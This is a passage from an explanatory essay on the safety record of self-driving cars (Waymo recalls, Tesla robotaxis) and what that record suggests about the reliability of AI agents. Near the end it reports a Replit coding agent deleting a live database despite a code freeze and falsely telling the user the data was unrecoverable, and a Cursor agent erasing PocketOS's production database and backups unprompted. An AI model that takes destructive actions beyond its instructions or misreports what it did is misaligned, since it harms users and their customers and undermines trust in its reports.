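Axios reported in *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) that the outage also disrupted cellular networks. That could have made it harder for the cars to reach anyone, but Waymo attributes the delays to the volume of requests in its filing.

Each wait did a fixed amount of harm in the left-turn example at the beginning, but here the harm depended on how many other cars were waiting. When one car asks for confirmation, it loses a few seconds and may avoid a serious crash. When hundreds of cars ask during a blackout, each can lose several minutes, and together they can block streets that fire engines need. Waymo wrote that it had introduced the confirmation requests "out of an abundance of caution during our early deployment." The requests suited a small fleet, but they stayed in place as the fleet grew.

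Outside experts mostly blamed the company's operations. Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Missy Cummings of George Mason University thought the incident showed that remote assistance needs regulation, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Waymo took almost an hour to suspend rides after requests surged, and the first lights had gone out five hours before that. But Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, told city supervisors that the software's "cautious approach to intersections with fully dark traffic signals" was part of the problem, according to The Voice of San Francisco.

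### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, so staff can react earlier. It also told the supervisors that it had improved its staffing for major incidents. It built a way to mark an area as blacked out, which lets its cars cross dark intersections with fewer requests for help.

Marking a blackout area can improve the cars' judgment without making them less cautious. Suppose that on a normal day one in every 10,000 traffic lights has lost power, and the software fails to detect one in every 10,000 working lights. If a light appears dark, there is about a 50 percent chance that it is really on, and possibly red, so the car should request help. Now suppose the car is in an area marked as a blackout, where nine out of ten lights are off. The chance that an apparently dark light is really on falls to about one in 90,000. The car will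 therefore request help much less often, even if its threshold for going is unchanged.

These fixes matter less to an emergency crew that needs a particular car moved right away. During the blackout, Mayor Daniel Lurie texted Waymo's chief executive five times in three hours, listing places where its cars were blocking traffic, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that city dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. A 2024 state law gave companies until July 2026 to start connecting such calls to a person within 30 seconds.

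At a city hearing in March, the fire and emergency departments asked Waymo to feed their "avoid the area" notices directly into its software so its cars would stay out of emergency zones. Waymo's representative could not commit to that or say how many extra staff the company had hired.

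## School buses, closed freeways and police signals: regulators act on Waymo, 2025 and 2026

Federal and California regulators stepped in during 2025 and 2026 after Waymo's cars, which had become good at avoiding collisions, repeatedly responded incorrectly to school buses with flashing red lights, rows of traffic cones and police officers' raised hands. All three mean that a driver must wait or keep out, even if the road ahead is clear.

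### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On September 22, 2025, a Waymo with no safety operator came out of a side street in Atlanta, next to a school bus that was letting students off. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to the students, and drove down the road past the bus's entire left side.

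NHTSA learned of the incident from a media report and opened an investigation on October 17. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so the agency thought it very likely that similar incidents had already happened.

Austin's school district documented 19 school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles. In one, the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Atlanta's public schools recorded six more violations.

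The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while buses were loading and unloading. Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company by email whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall. On December 5 Waymo announced a recall but said it would not suspend service, because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025).

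### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the defect in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software was designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles," including public buses and school buses, which is sensible when a city bus is trying to pull out. The problem began with a software release on August 20, 2025, that changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes identified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

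In terms of the earlier left-turn example, the software overestimated the harm of waiting. Moving can be worth a little more risk when a car is holding up a bus, but a school bus that is loading children isn't being held up. A feature meant to reduce unnecessary waiting therefore made cars go when they should have stayed stopped. In its filing, Waymo does not connect the defect to the more assertive driving style it adopted that year.

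Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents. The company installed a fix on all 3,067 affected cars between November 5 and 17. The new software no longer prioritizes making way for another vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus. On December 2 Waymo's safety board reviewed the issue, including how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the defect and no collisions.

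### Violations after the fix

The violations in Austin continued after the recall and had reached 23 by late January, according to Education Week (2026). The NTSB opened its own investigation on January 23.

One of these later cases had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. On the morning of January 12, an empty Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students on a road in Austin. The car sent its remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No." The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus during the same stop.

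The car had been cautious enough to stop and request help, so the November fix may well have worked as intended. The person who answered made the error. Waymo wrote in 2020 that its cars did not depend on remote staff for anything safety-critical, but judging whether children might be crossing the road is surely safety-critical. Waiting until the bus left would probably have delayed the empty car by a minute or so.

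On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation of whether a recall fixed the problem. Query RQ26006 covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. NHTSA had identified "a large number of reported incidents," most of them after November 17, 2025, when Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The agency has yet to determine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

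The fix could have reduced the rate of violations even if most of them came after it, because the defective software was in wide use for only about two months. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Waymo's cars illegally passed 20 buses in those two months and 25 in the four months after the fix. Most of the violations would have come after the fix, but the monthly rate would have dropped by more than a third. Waymo had said the fix was sufficient, though, and even a lower rate of violations would contradict that.

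Waymo replied that it had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is encouraging, but schools close for much of the summer, and some violations, including the first incident in Waymo's own recall filing, do not lead to a citation.

### Closed freeways

By 2026 Waymo was also offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. Its cars had trouble with construction there from the spring on:

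| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving |
| June 8 | Waymo decides on a recall |
| June 16 to 29 | Waymo installs new software, and its cars begin returning to freeways on June 25 |
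| November 5 | Three cars enter a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco |
| November 6 | A car tries to pass highway patrol cars on Interstate 280 in San Francisco |
| November 9 | Waymo records three more closed-lane incidents |
| November 11 | The California DMV bars Waymo's driverless cars from freeways |

Waymo gave two causes for the spring incidents in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In some cases the software did not recognize the construction zone. In others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The filing does not name those hazards, but software that favors a path without obstacles could rate a closed lane as the safest part of the road.

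The recall, which Waymo filed with NHTSA on June 17, covered 3,871 vehicles. The new software was better at recognizing construction zones and gave them more weight relative to other hazards, both of which are improvements in judgment. It also made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone, which adds caution. Waymo also changed its operations to keep its fleet away from planned construction and to give cars more remote help if they entered a zone anyway. The cars returned to freeways gradually. Holt (2026) was still reporting the return as news on July 29, in *Waymos Are Starting To Run On Freeways Again*.

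The incidents resumed in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. That makes 11 in 40 days, compared with at least 13 in 38 days in the spring. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period, so the rate per mile may have fallen a lot or hardly at all.

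In the I-280 incident, the highway patrol was running a traffic break, in which officers hold back all lanes of a freeway to slow the traffic behind them. The Waymo tried to get past and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, described footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to make it slow down. The video had spread widely by the time the DMV's decision became public on November 17.

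### A ban on one type of road

The DMV said Waymo's driverless freeway operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. It restricted both Waymo's deployment permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The cars could still carry passengers on city streets, and Waymo continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

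Waymo must show that its system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before it can return to California's freeways. The DMV has not said when it will decide. Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents" and said nobody was hurt on US 101.

The DMV had treated Cruise differently in 2023, when it suspended all of the company's driverless permits after the October crash. Under California's 2026 rules, the DMV can also restrict part of a fleet's driving without suspending all of it.

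A narrower penalty gives a company different incentives. In the left-turn example, a company that could lose its permit after any crash had reason to set a much stricter threshold for every turn. But making Waymo's cars more hesitant at intersections would not get them back on freeways. The most direct way back is to fix how they handle closures and police. Waymo could also satisfy the DMV partly through caution, for example by avoiding any freeway with planned construction nearby.

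Regulators may also be quicker to impose a smaller penalty. The DMV restricted Waymo six days after the US 101 incident, in which nobody was injured, but suspended Cruise only after a car dragged a pedestrian. This is only one comparison, though, and Cruise's poor disclosure also affected the DMV's 2023 decision.

The DMV has no authority outside California, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in its other markets. It told Paoletto that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Pausing everywhere made sense because the cars share their software and the year's first freeway incidents had been in Phoenix. It would also have been hard to defend continuing in Phoenix or Miami after a regulator had called the same system an imminent hazard, though Waymo did not give that as a reason.

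### An officer's directions

On November 19 Waymo filed two more recalls, which together dealt with closed lanes and police signals. According to Rivers, each appeared to cover all 4,488 of Waymo's driverless vehicles, across both the fifth and sixth generations of its driving system.

The first recall concerns cars that enter a closed freeway lane and keep driving in it. Waymo had no software fix as of November 30 and is keeping the cars off freeways in the meantime.

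The other recall is about intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision that Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes only briefly. A Waymo had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo finished installing a fix on November 6, almost two weeks before it filed the recall.

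The car probably lost sight of the officer and then acted as if the instruction no longer applied. If so, the error resembles the one in Tempe, where Uber's software kept discarding Elaine Herzberg's earlier positions. A human driver signaled to stop by an officer remembers the signal when a passing truck blocks the view. Software that stored the instruction could also better determine when it is safe to go, because it could wait for the officer's next signal instead of hesitating at every intersection where a person is standing.

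### Why the crash record did not protect Waymo

Waymo repeatedly answered criticism by pointing to its low crash rate, but NHTSA and the DMV still acted. When Waymo announced the school bus recall, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told The Robot Report that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers did. He added that high safety standards also meant "recognizing when our behavior should be better."

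A good average can hide dangerous behavior in rare situations. If each of the 11 closed-lane incidents in the fall had injured someone, and Waymo had added them to its injury crashes through June, its advantage over human drivers would have dropped only from 82 to 81 percent. Waymo's human benchmark also leaves out freeways, so the comparison is of little use for judging freeway driving.

The fact that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision isn't very reassuring either. By the same reasoning as in the RAND calculation, even if each incident had a 24 percent chance of causing a collision, there would be a 5 percent chance that none of the 11 did. The true risk was probably much lower, but the DMV couldn't establish that from so few cases. To get better statistics, it would have had to wait for more cars to drive past construction workers.

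The same applies to school buses. A car that passes a bus with its stop arm out usually hits nobody, because usually no child is in its path. The law still requires drivers to stop because they often can't see a child coming around the front of the bus. Waymo's cars can detect pedestrians faster than people can, and Waymo noted in its filing that they could still do this while passing a bus, but their sensors can't see through a bus either.

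### Repairs that did not carry over

In its school bus recall, Waymo corrected software that prioritized not blocking a vehicle over staying stopped for a school bus. Six months later, it found that its software also prioritized avoiding other hazards over staying out of a construction zone. In both cases, the software gave too much weight to a legitimate reason to move and too little to a rule that should have come first.

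The June update was also narrow in its handling of emergency vehicles, improving the cars' response only when a car detected that it might be in a construction zone. Nothing in the accounts of the I-280 incident suggests there was a construction zone nearby, so the improvement may not have applied when the Waymo tried to pass the highway patrol. A human driver who had learned to respect police cars at a construction site would not have to be taught separately to respect them on an open freeway.

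The US 101 incident is harder to explain, because the June recall was supposed to fix that kind of mistake. Waymo attributed the closed-lane incidents to "unusual circumstances," according to Claims Journal, but construction is routine on American freeways. Cones, barriers and signs differ from site to site, so a system could handle most closures correctly and still fail at a few.

Outsiders can't tell how many closures the cars handled correctly, because only the failures attract attention. If the June update prevented fifty entries into closures for every one it missed, it greatly improved the cars' judgment but still left workers at risk. The DMV would need to know how many closures and traffic breaks the cars encountered, as well as how many they drove into, to tell a good but incomplete repair from a poor one.

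## The lesson commentators drew for general AI, 2022 to 2026

Well before the freeway ban, commentators were using self-driving cars to predict how other AI systems would develop. Some concluded that making a system dependable takes far longer than building a good demonstration. Others concluded that companies with poor safety lose out to safer ones, at least when regulators can take away their permits. If both are right, agents need years of work on rare failures, and their developers have a commercial reason to do it.

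### Average and worst cases

In 2022 Alyssa Vance asked why self-driving cars still seemed stuck in testing when AI had advanced so quickly in language and images. Vance answered that researchers usually judge AI models by their average performance, while a car has to match human drivers in the worst cases. On a standard test of reading handwritten digits, the best models score about 99.9 percent. The test can't measure much beyond that, because it has only 10,000 images and a few are ambiguous.

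Americans have about one fatal accident per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions a mile, roughly one decision in 10 billion ends in a death. Vance compared this with text-generating models from Redwood Research, which was working specifically on worst-case performance. The models failed about 3 times in 100,000, roughly 300,000 times the rate for human drivers.

The comparison exaggerates the gap, because most bad decisions on the road don't kill anyone. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers, 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, works out to one crash per about 27 million decisions. Even by that measure, the text models failed about 800 times as often as drivers.

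Vance had also worked on an AI for McDonald's drive-throughs. Its language model was not allowed to generate text, and people approved every line of dialogue in advance. Vance roughly estimated that a model would have to offend at most one customer in 2.5 billion to match McDonald's employees.

Companies have since let chatbots write their own replies without meeting any such standard. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot. It behaved erratically in long conversations, which its developers evidently hadn't expected people to have. Microsoft limited the length of conversations and kept the chatbot running, much as a robotaxi company might shrink its operating area after a crash. Poor worst-case performance delays a product only when a rare failure would do serious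 harm.

Vance thought this could be mildly good news for AI safety, since companies would have to limit their systems' worst behavior for business reasons. But the same work could produce systems that look safe and almost always are, but that fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Waymo's cars, which rarely injure anyone but kept driving into closed freeway lanes, are a much milder example.

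### Judgment with missing information

Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA, made a broader argument in her 2023 IEEE Spectrum article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. She wrote that driving software and language models both make statistical guesses about what comes next, and that neither can assess whether a guess is good enough to act on. Her main example was a June 2022 crash in which a Cruise car stopped halfway through a left turn. She expected language models to do just as badly when the world doesn't match their training data.

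Cummings also described a Cruise car that hit the back of an articulated bus in March 2023. According to Cruise, the software estimated the position of the bus's rear using the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and rejected lidar data that showed the correct position. Cummings used the case to warn about model drift, in which the world gradually stops matching what a model has learned, so developers have to keep updating the model.

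Cummings's claim that such systems can't assess their own guesses was too strong. In Austin, a Waymo detected its own uncertainty about a school bus and referred the question to remote staff. Cummings also wrote that self-driving cars had roughly twice as many rear-end collisions as human drivers, but later IIHS data on Waymo don't support this.

Her warning about maintenance has held up better. It may even have been incomplete, because a software update introduced Waymo's school bus defect. Developers have to keep changing their systems, and any change can break something that used to work.

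### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled that a flawless demonstration ride in one of Google's cars around 2014 had made him think the technology was nearly ready. Waymo didn't open its driverless service to the public until 2020.

Karpathy calls what happened in between a "march of nines." A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time has one nine, 99 percent is two nines, and 99.9 percent is three. Each nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought the team got through two or three in his five years at Tesla.

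If each nine takes *k* years, cutting the failure rate from *f*₀ to *f* takes

*T* = *k* × log₁₀(*f*₀ / *f*).

At Tesla's pace, *k*, the time needed to add each nine of reliability, was about 1.7 to 2.5 years. Going from 90 percent to 99.999 percent adds four nines, which would take roughly 7 to 10 years. This is a rule of thumb from one person's experience. A larger team or better tools could shorten *k*, and AI now does a growing share of such engineering work.

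Later nines of reliability are hard to reach partly because the remaining failures are rarer. Each time a company cuts its failure rate tenfold, it needs about ten times as much driving, real or simulated, to find the same number of failures. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving cars with AlphaZero, which learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving companies also improved their software, drove more and learned from the results, but this took them more than two decades because safety limited how much they could expand in each round. Narayanan and Kapoor call the result a "capability-reliability gap" and think it has held back AI agents as well. Even a wrongly booked trip costs enough that developers can't simply let agents learn from their mistakes on real customers.

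Patel objected that much of the work on cars went into perception and common sense, which language models already have to some extent, and that running another copy of a model costs much less than building another car. Karpathy agreed about the cost but was not convinced that the models' general knowledge would save so much work, since that knowledge still had many gaps.

He also thought that serious software development needs as much care as driving, because one mistake could expose millions of people's Social Security numbers. Patel added that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, but a coding agent with a similar error rate would make its first serious mistake much sooner because it writes code continuously.

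### Why errors don't simply multiply

An agent's task can involve many steps, and a small error rate at each step can add up. Nikhil Mungel, a software engineer writing in VentureBeat, applied Karpathy's idea to this problem. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, the agent gets through *n* steps without an error with probability *p*ⁿ:

| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
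|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

By this calculation, an agent that is right 99 percent of the time at each step would fail most 100-step tasks. But the calculation treats every error as final. Suppose the agent notices a share *d* of its errors and redoes those steps until it either succeeds or makes an error it doesn't notice. Each step then ends correctly with probability

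*p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)*d*).

If an agent gets 99 percent of steps right (*p* = 0.99) and notices and fixes 90 percent of its errors (*d* = 0.9), its success rate per step rises to about 0.999, and it completes 90 percent of its 100-step tasks instead of 37 percent. Programming suits this kind of repair because an agent can run tests and undo a bad change. Self-driving cars also correct their errors, as when they drift a few inches in a lane and steer back.

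Some steps can't be undone, such as sending a payment or deleting the only copy of a file. If 5 of the 100 steps are irreversible, the agent's success rate drops only from 90 to about 86 percent, but in almost 5 percent of tasks it will have done something it can't undo. The agent should be most cautious at the irreversible steps. Mungel recommends that agents take reversible actions by default and ask for confirmation before irreversible ones. Asking before all 100 steps would be more cautious, but it would make the agent hardly worth using.

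Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misunderstands one task in a hundred and gets every step of it wrong, but makes no mistakes in the others, gets 99 percent of its steps right and finishes 99 percent of its tasks. But clustering can hurt a company that runs many agents, because a failure in something they share, such as a login system, can stop all of them at once, much as the San Francisco blackout stopped hundreds of Waymos.

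### The forecasts in late 2026

Agents have improved faster than the history of self-driving would suggest. Karpathy told Patel that the leading coding agents still felt like elementary-school students. A year later, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task has 500 steps, an agent that never corrected its errors would need to get each step right 99.86 percent of the time to finish half of its tasks. Some of the improvement therefore probably comes from agents getting better at correcting their errors.

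Karpathy was also a little too pessimistic about robotaxis, which he described as "nowhere near done," with minimal deployments. Waymo's total driverless mileage grew by more than half in the first six months of 2026, although the freeway ban shows that the company still had work to do.

None of this refutes the claim about dependability. An agent can finish most of its tasks and still occasionally do serious damage, and measuring how often that happens takes many more trials than measuring how much the agent can do. Measuring deaths per mile for self-driving cars posed the same problem. The forecasts seem to have underestimated how useful agents could become before they were dependable, perhaps because an unreliable coding agent is still useful when someone can check its work, whereas an unreliable car is of little use.

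### Whether safer companies win

Developers also need a reason to pay for the later nines. Narayanan and Kapoor think that competition, with some help from regulators, can provide one. They compare four companies:

| Company | Approach to safety, in their account | Main source of money | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Conservative and fairly open, with the best results | Alphabet | Largest American service |
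| Cruise | More aggressive, with worse results | General Motors | Closed |
| Tesla | Aggressive, accused of testing on its customers | Its car business | Small driverless service |
| Uber | Notoriously lax | Its ride-hailing business | Sold its self-driving unit in 2020 |

They write that market success "has been strongly correlated with safety," and they think the link is causal. In their view, Cruise fell behind Waymo largely because it lost its permits, and safety problems contributed to Uber's failure after the Tempe crash. They think regulation played a small but helpful role. Federal and state agencies mostly set standards and gathered evidence, while the threat of losing a license kept companies in check.

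Their explanation is that companies compete by cutting corners on safety when others bear the cost of accidents. Customers can't easily judge how safe a product is, so a careful company may get no credit for it. Steamboat, mining and meatpacking companies cut corners in this way until regulation made them pay for their own accidents. A robotaxi company that loses its permit after a crash bears a large loss itself.

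Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect this to happen everywhere. They argue that social media companies put too little effort into the safety of their recommendation algorithms, and that competition from TikTok pushed its rivals to rely on these algorithms more. Market forces didn't correct this, and regulators were slow to act. One reason for the difference is that people can usually trace a crash to a product, and the company's reputation suffers immediately, while researchers still disagree about what harm social media does. Another is that society has had more than a century to develop expectations about safe transport. In the early decades of the car, people didn't think safety was the manufacturer's responsibility.

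Commentators expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. A customer can trace the damage when an agent wipes their database, but probably nobody will notice if an agent gives millions of people slightly worse financial advice.

### Other explanations for Waymo's lead

Four companies are too few to establish much. If safety had nothing to do with success, the safest of the four would still have a one-in-four chance of being the most successful. It is also easier to call a company's safety culture lax once the company has failed.

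Waymo had advantages besides caution. Google started the project in 2009, years before Cruise or Uber's self-driving unit existed, and Alphabet could afford to fund it for more than a decade before it became a business. Alphabet's money may explain some of Waymo's caution, because a company that doesn't need revenue soon can expand slowly. Better software could also have produced both the low crash rate and the commercial success, even if customers and regulators didn't reward safety.

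The wider industry's record suggests that money matters in developing self-driving cars but isn't enough. Apple, one of the richest companies in the world, gave up on its car. Argo, which Ford and Volkswagen funded, shut down in 2022, and Lyft sold its self-driving unit to Toyota. Avoiding a scandal wasn't enough either, since neither Argo nor Lyft had a crash like Uber's or Cruise's.

Cruise is the best evidence that the link is causal. It was fairly close to Waymo when it lost its permits in October 2023 and had to stop, having driven a little over 5 million miles without a driver, against about 7 million for Waymo. But part of the penalty was for poor disclosure, and a company could respond to that by being more honest with regulators without making its cars any safer. GM also eventually stopped funding Cruise, for reasons that went beyond the crash.

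### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because it has plenty of money and has expanded quickly despite criticism. In 2025 they wrote that it was not yet clear how much Tesla's attitude to safety would hurt the company.

Tesla launched its service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen Model Y cars, each with a human observer in the front seat, according to Techdirt's *Trump NHTSA ‘Investigates’ Tesla Robotaxis* (2025). It began removing the observers on January 22, 2026. By the end of September its cars had driven nearly 2 million miles without an observer. Waymo had driven more than a hundred times as far, but over a much longer period.

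On September 3 Tesla began carrying passengers in the Cybercab, a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The same day, NHTSA opened an inquiry into how Tesla had certified that the car met federal safety standards, many of which assume a human driver (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the agency checks afterward. According to Lambert's *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell* (2026), the agency ordered Tesla a week later to answer 21 requests under oath, with penalties of up to $139 million for failing to answer fully and truthfully.

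In October NHTSA also began evaluating a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists no crashes or injuries, and the petitioner's evidence was three video links. The agency has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

Tesla's public account of its safety is more favorable than its crash reports to NHTSA. In July its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents," according to *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026). The NHTSA reports include three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter post that is very critical of the company. Including 19 earlier crashes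 with an observer on board, the total is 43.

Tesla's crash rate probably fell from around 20 crashes per million driverless miles to around 10, though Motorhead interprets the rise in crashes as a decline in safety. Tesla's figures show that about 1.6 million of its nearly 2 million driverless miles came after the July announcement. Many of the crashes were also trivial. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes one with an SUV at 0.4 miles per hour. Four of the eight Cybercab crashes involved supervised cars.

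Injuries would be a better measure, but there are too few to compare. Motorhead counts one driverless Tesla crash with an injury, or about 0.5 per million miles, compared with 0.67 for Waymo. With a single event, Tesla's true rate could be anywhere from near zero to 2.8. Even that one injury is uncertain, because Loynds reports that a 5-mile-per-hour Cybercab crash in Austin involved a hospital, while Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* says both of the Cybercab's injury crashes happened at higher speeds with a test driver aboard.

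The role of Tesla's remote staff is more worrying. In five of the 43 crashes, a remote operator was driving the car. In four of those, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself, so the automated system had been cautious and a person then drove the car into something. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports that Waymo and Zoox have filed since 2021 describe a remote operator driving at the time of a crash. Crash reports can't show how many remotely driven trips ended safely. Tesla reported its automated system as engaged in all five crashes, even though a remote operator was driving, and in two of them it didn't list the remote operator in the driver field. After Cruise, a company has good reason to describe such crashes fully.

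Tesla has been cautious in some ways. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab turns 10-minute Austin trip into 70-minute detour*, reported that in September the Cybercab still couldn't use highways and that one rider's 10-minute trip in Austin took 70 minutes. The company also can't offer paid driverless rides in California, where it would need permits. That fits the idea that licensing restrains companies, but it also shows that a company can start in a state with looser requirements.

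Tesla has enough money to wait a long time. Its operating income fell 56 percent in the third quarter of 2026 as it spent more on AI and robots, according to *Tesla (TSLA) releases Q3 2026 financial results* (Lambert, 2026). But it still had $45.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), reported for Tencent. A ban on the Cybercab would hurt Tesla much more than the maximum penalty in NHTSA's order, which would be about 0.3 percent of those holdings.

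### Telling safety from funding

Tesla's small share of the market doesn't yet support either explanation. It started driverless service more than five years after Waymo, it relies on cameras without lidar, and no regulator has shut its service down. If its cars turn out to injure more people than Waymo's and it keeps growing anyway, that would count heavily against the idea that safer companies win. If regulators or passengers stop it while it still has billions to spend, lack of money could not explain its failure.

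The injury data could become useful fairly soon. If Tesla's true injury rate were twice Waymo's, researchers would need roughly 15 million driverless miles from Tesla to have about an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Tesla could drive that far within two years at its recent pace, and sooner if it keeps expanding. Researchers would also have to match the two fleets by city and type of road, and use mileage figures that someone other than Tesla had checked.

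Zoox could provide another comparison, since Amazon can fund it for as long as Alphabet can fund Waymo. The timing of changes within each company would also be useful evidence. If safety drives success, ridership and investment should drop after serious incidents, even when the parent company is still willing to fund the business. Waymo's bookings after the freeway ban would be a good test, especially in cities where passengers can choose a rival. A drop only in California would suggest that permits matter more than reputation.

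## Pressure on developers of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

Companies that sell AI agents have also had public failures, but most agents don't need a permit that a regulator could suspend. The best-documented failures involve coding agents, which write software and can run commands on live systems.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with an agent made by Replit. He had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything. By SaaStr's account, he repeated this eleven times in capital letters. The agent ran database queries that came back empty, then deleted the live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

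The agent also told Lemkin that the data could not be restored, but he later recovered it himself, according to Fortune (2025). The agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have generated a plausible answer. Lemkin lost time and some trust in the product, but he could have lost the data permanently if he had believed the agent.

Lemkin had not realized that his test version and his live app shared one database. Within 72 hours Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced separate databases for the two, easier restoration, and a mode in which the agent can discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that they could enforce a code freeze.

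According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database and can only read a copy of it. The agent can still affect the live database indirectly, because changes it makes to the structure of the test database carry over when the owner publishes a new version of the app. Replit flags changes that could remove data and waits for the owner's approval.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

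On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. The agent was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, according to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*.

An AI agent deleted a database, though nobody had told it to. The single command took nine seconds and also erased the backups, because Railway, the company that hosted the data, kept them on the same storage volume. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explained that the agent had treated deletion as a reasonable step toward fixing something unrelated. Its access credentials also worked outside the staging environment.

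PocketOS was disrupted for more than 30 hours and began rebuilding its records by hand, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that some customers "literally cannot operate their businesses without us" (Crane's post on the deletion). Part of the loss therefore fell on these customers, rental companies that had no say in how PocketOS used the agent. Railway eventually recovered the data.

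Railway already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions they made on its website. Deletions requested by a program, including the agent's, took effect immediately and permanently. Tom's Hardware reported that Railway extended the 48-hour delay to those requests after the incident.

Railway knew about the difference before it changed the rule. Another customer had lost a database on April 13, and a Railway employee explained in a support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, that such deletions were permanent. Nothing in the thread indicates that an agent was involved. Publicity after the PocketOS deletion probably helped change the rule, though a second serious loss in two weeks would have been a good reason anyway.

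### Making mistakes cheaper

Replit and Railway mostly changed the systems around the agent. Replit's separate databases resemble a smaller operational design domain, since the agent can no longer work where it could do the most damage. Railway's delay reduces the harm from a wrong deletion.

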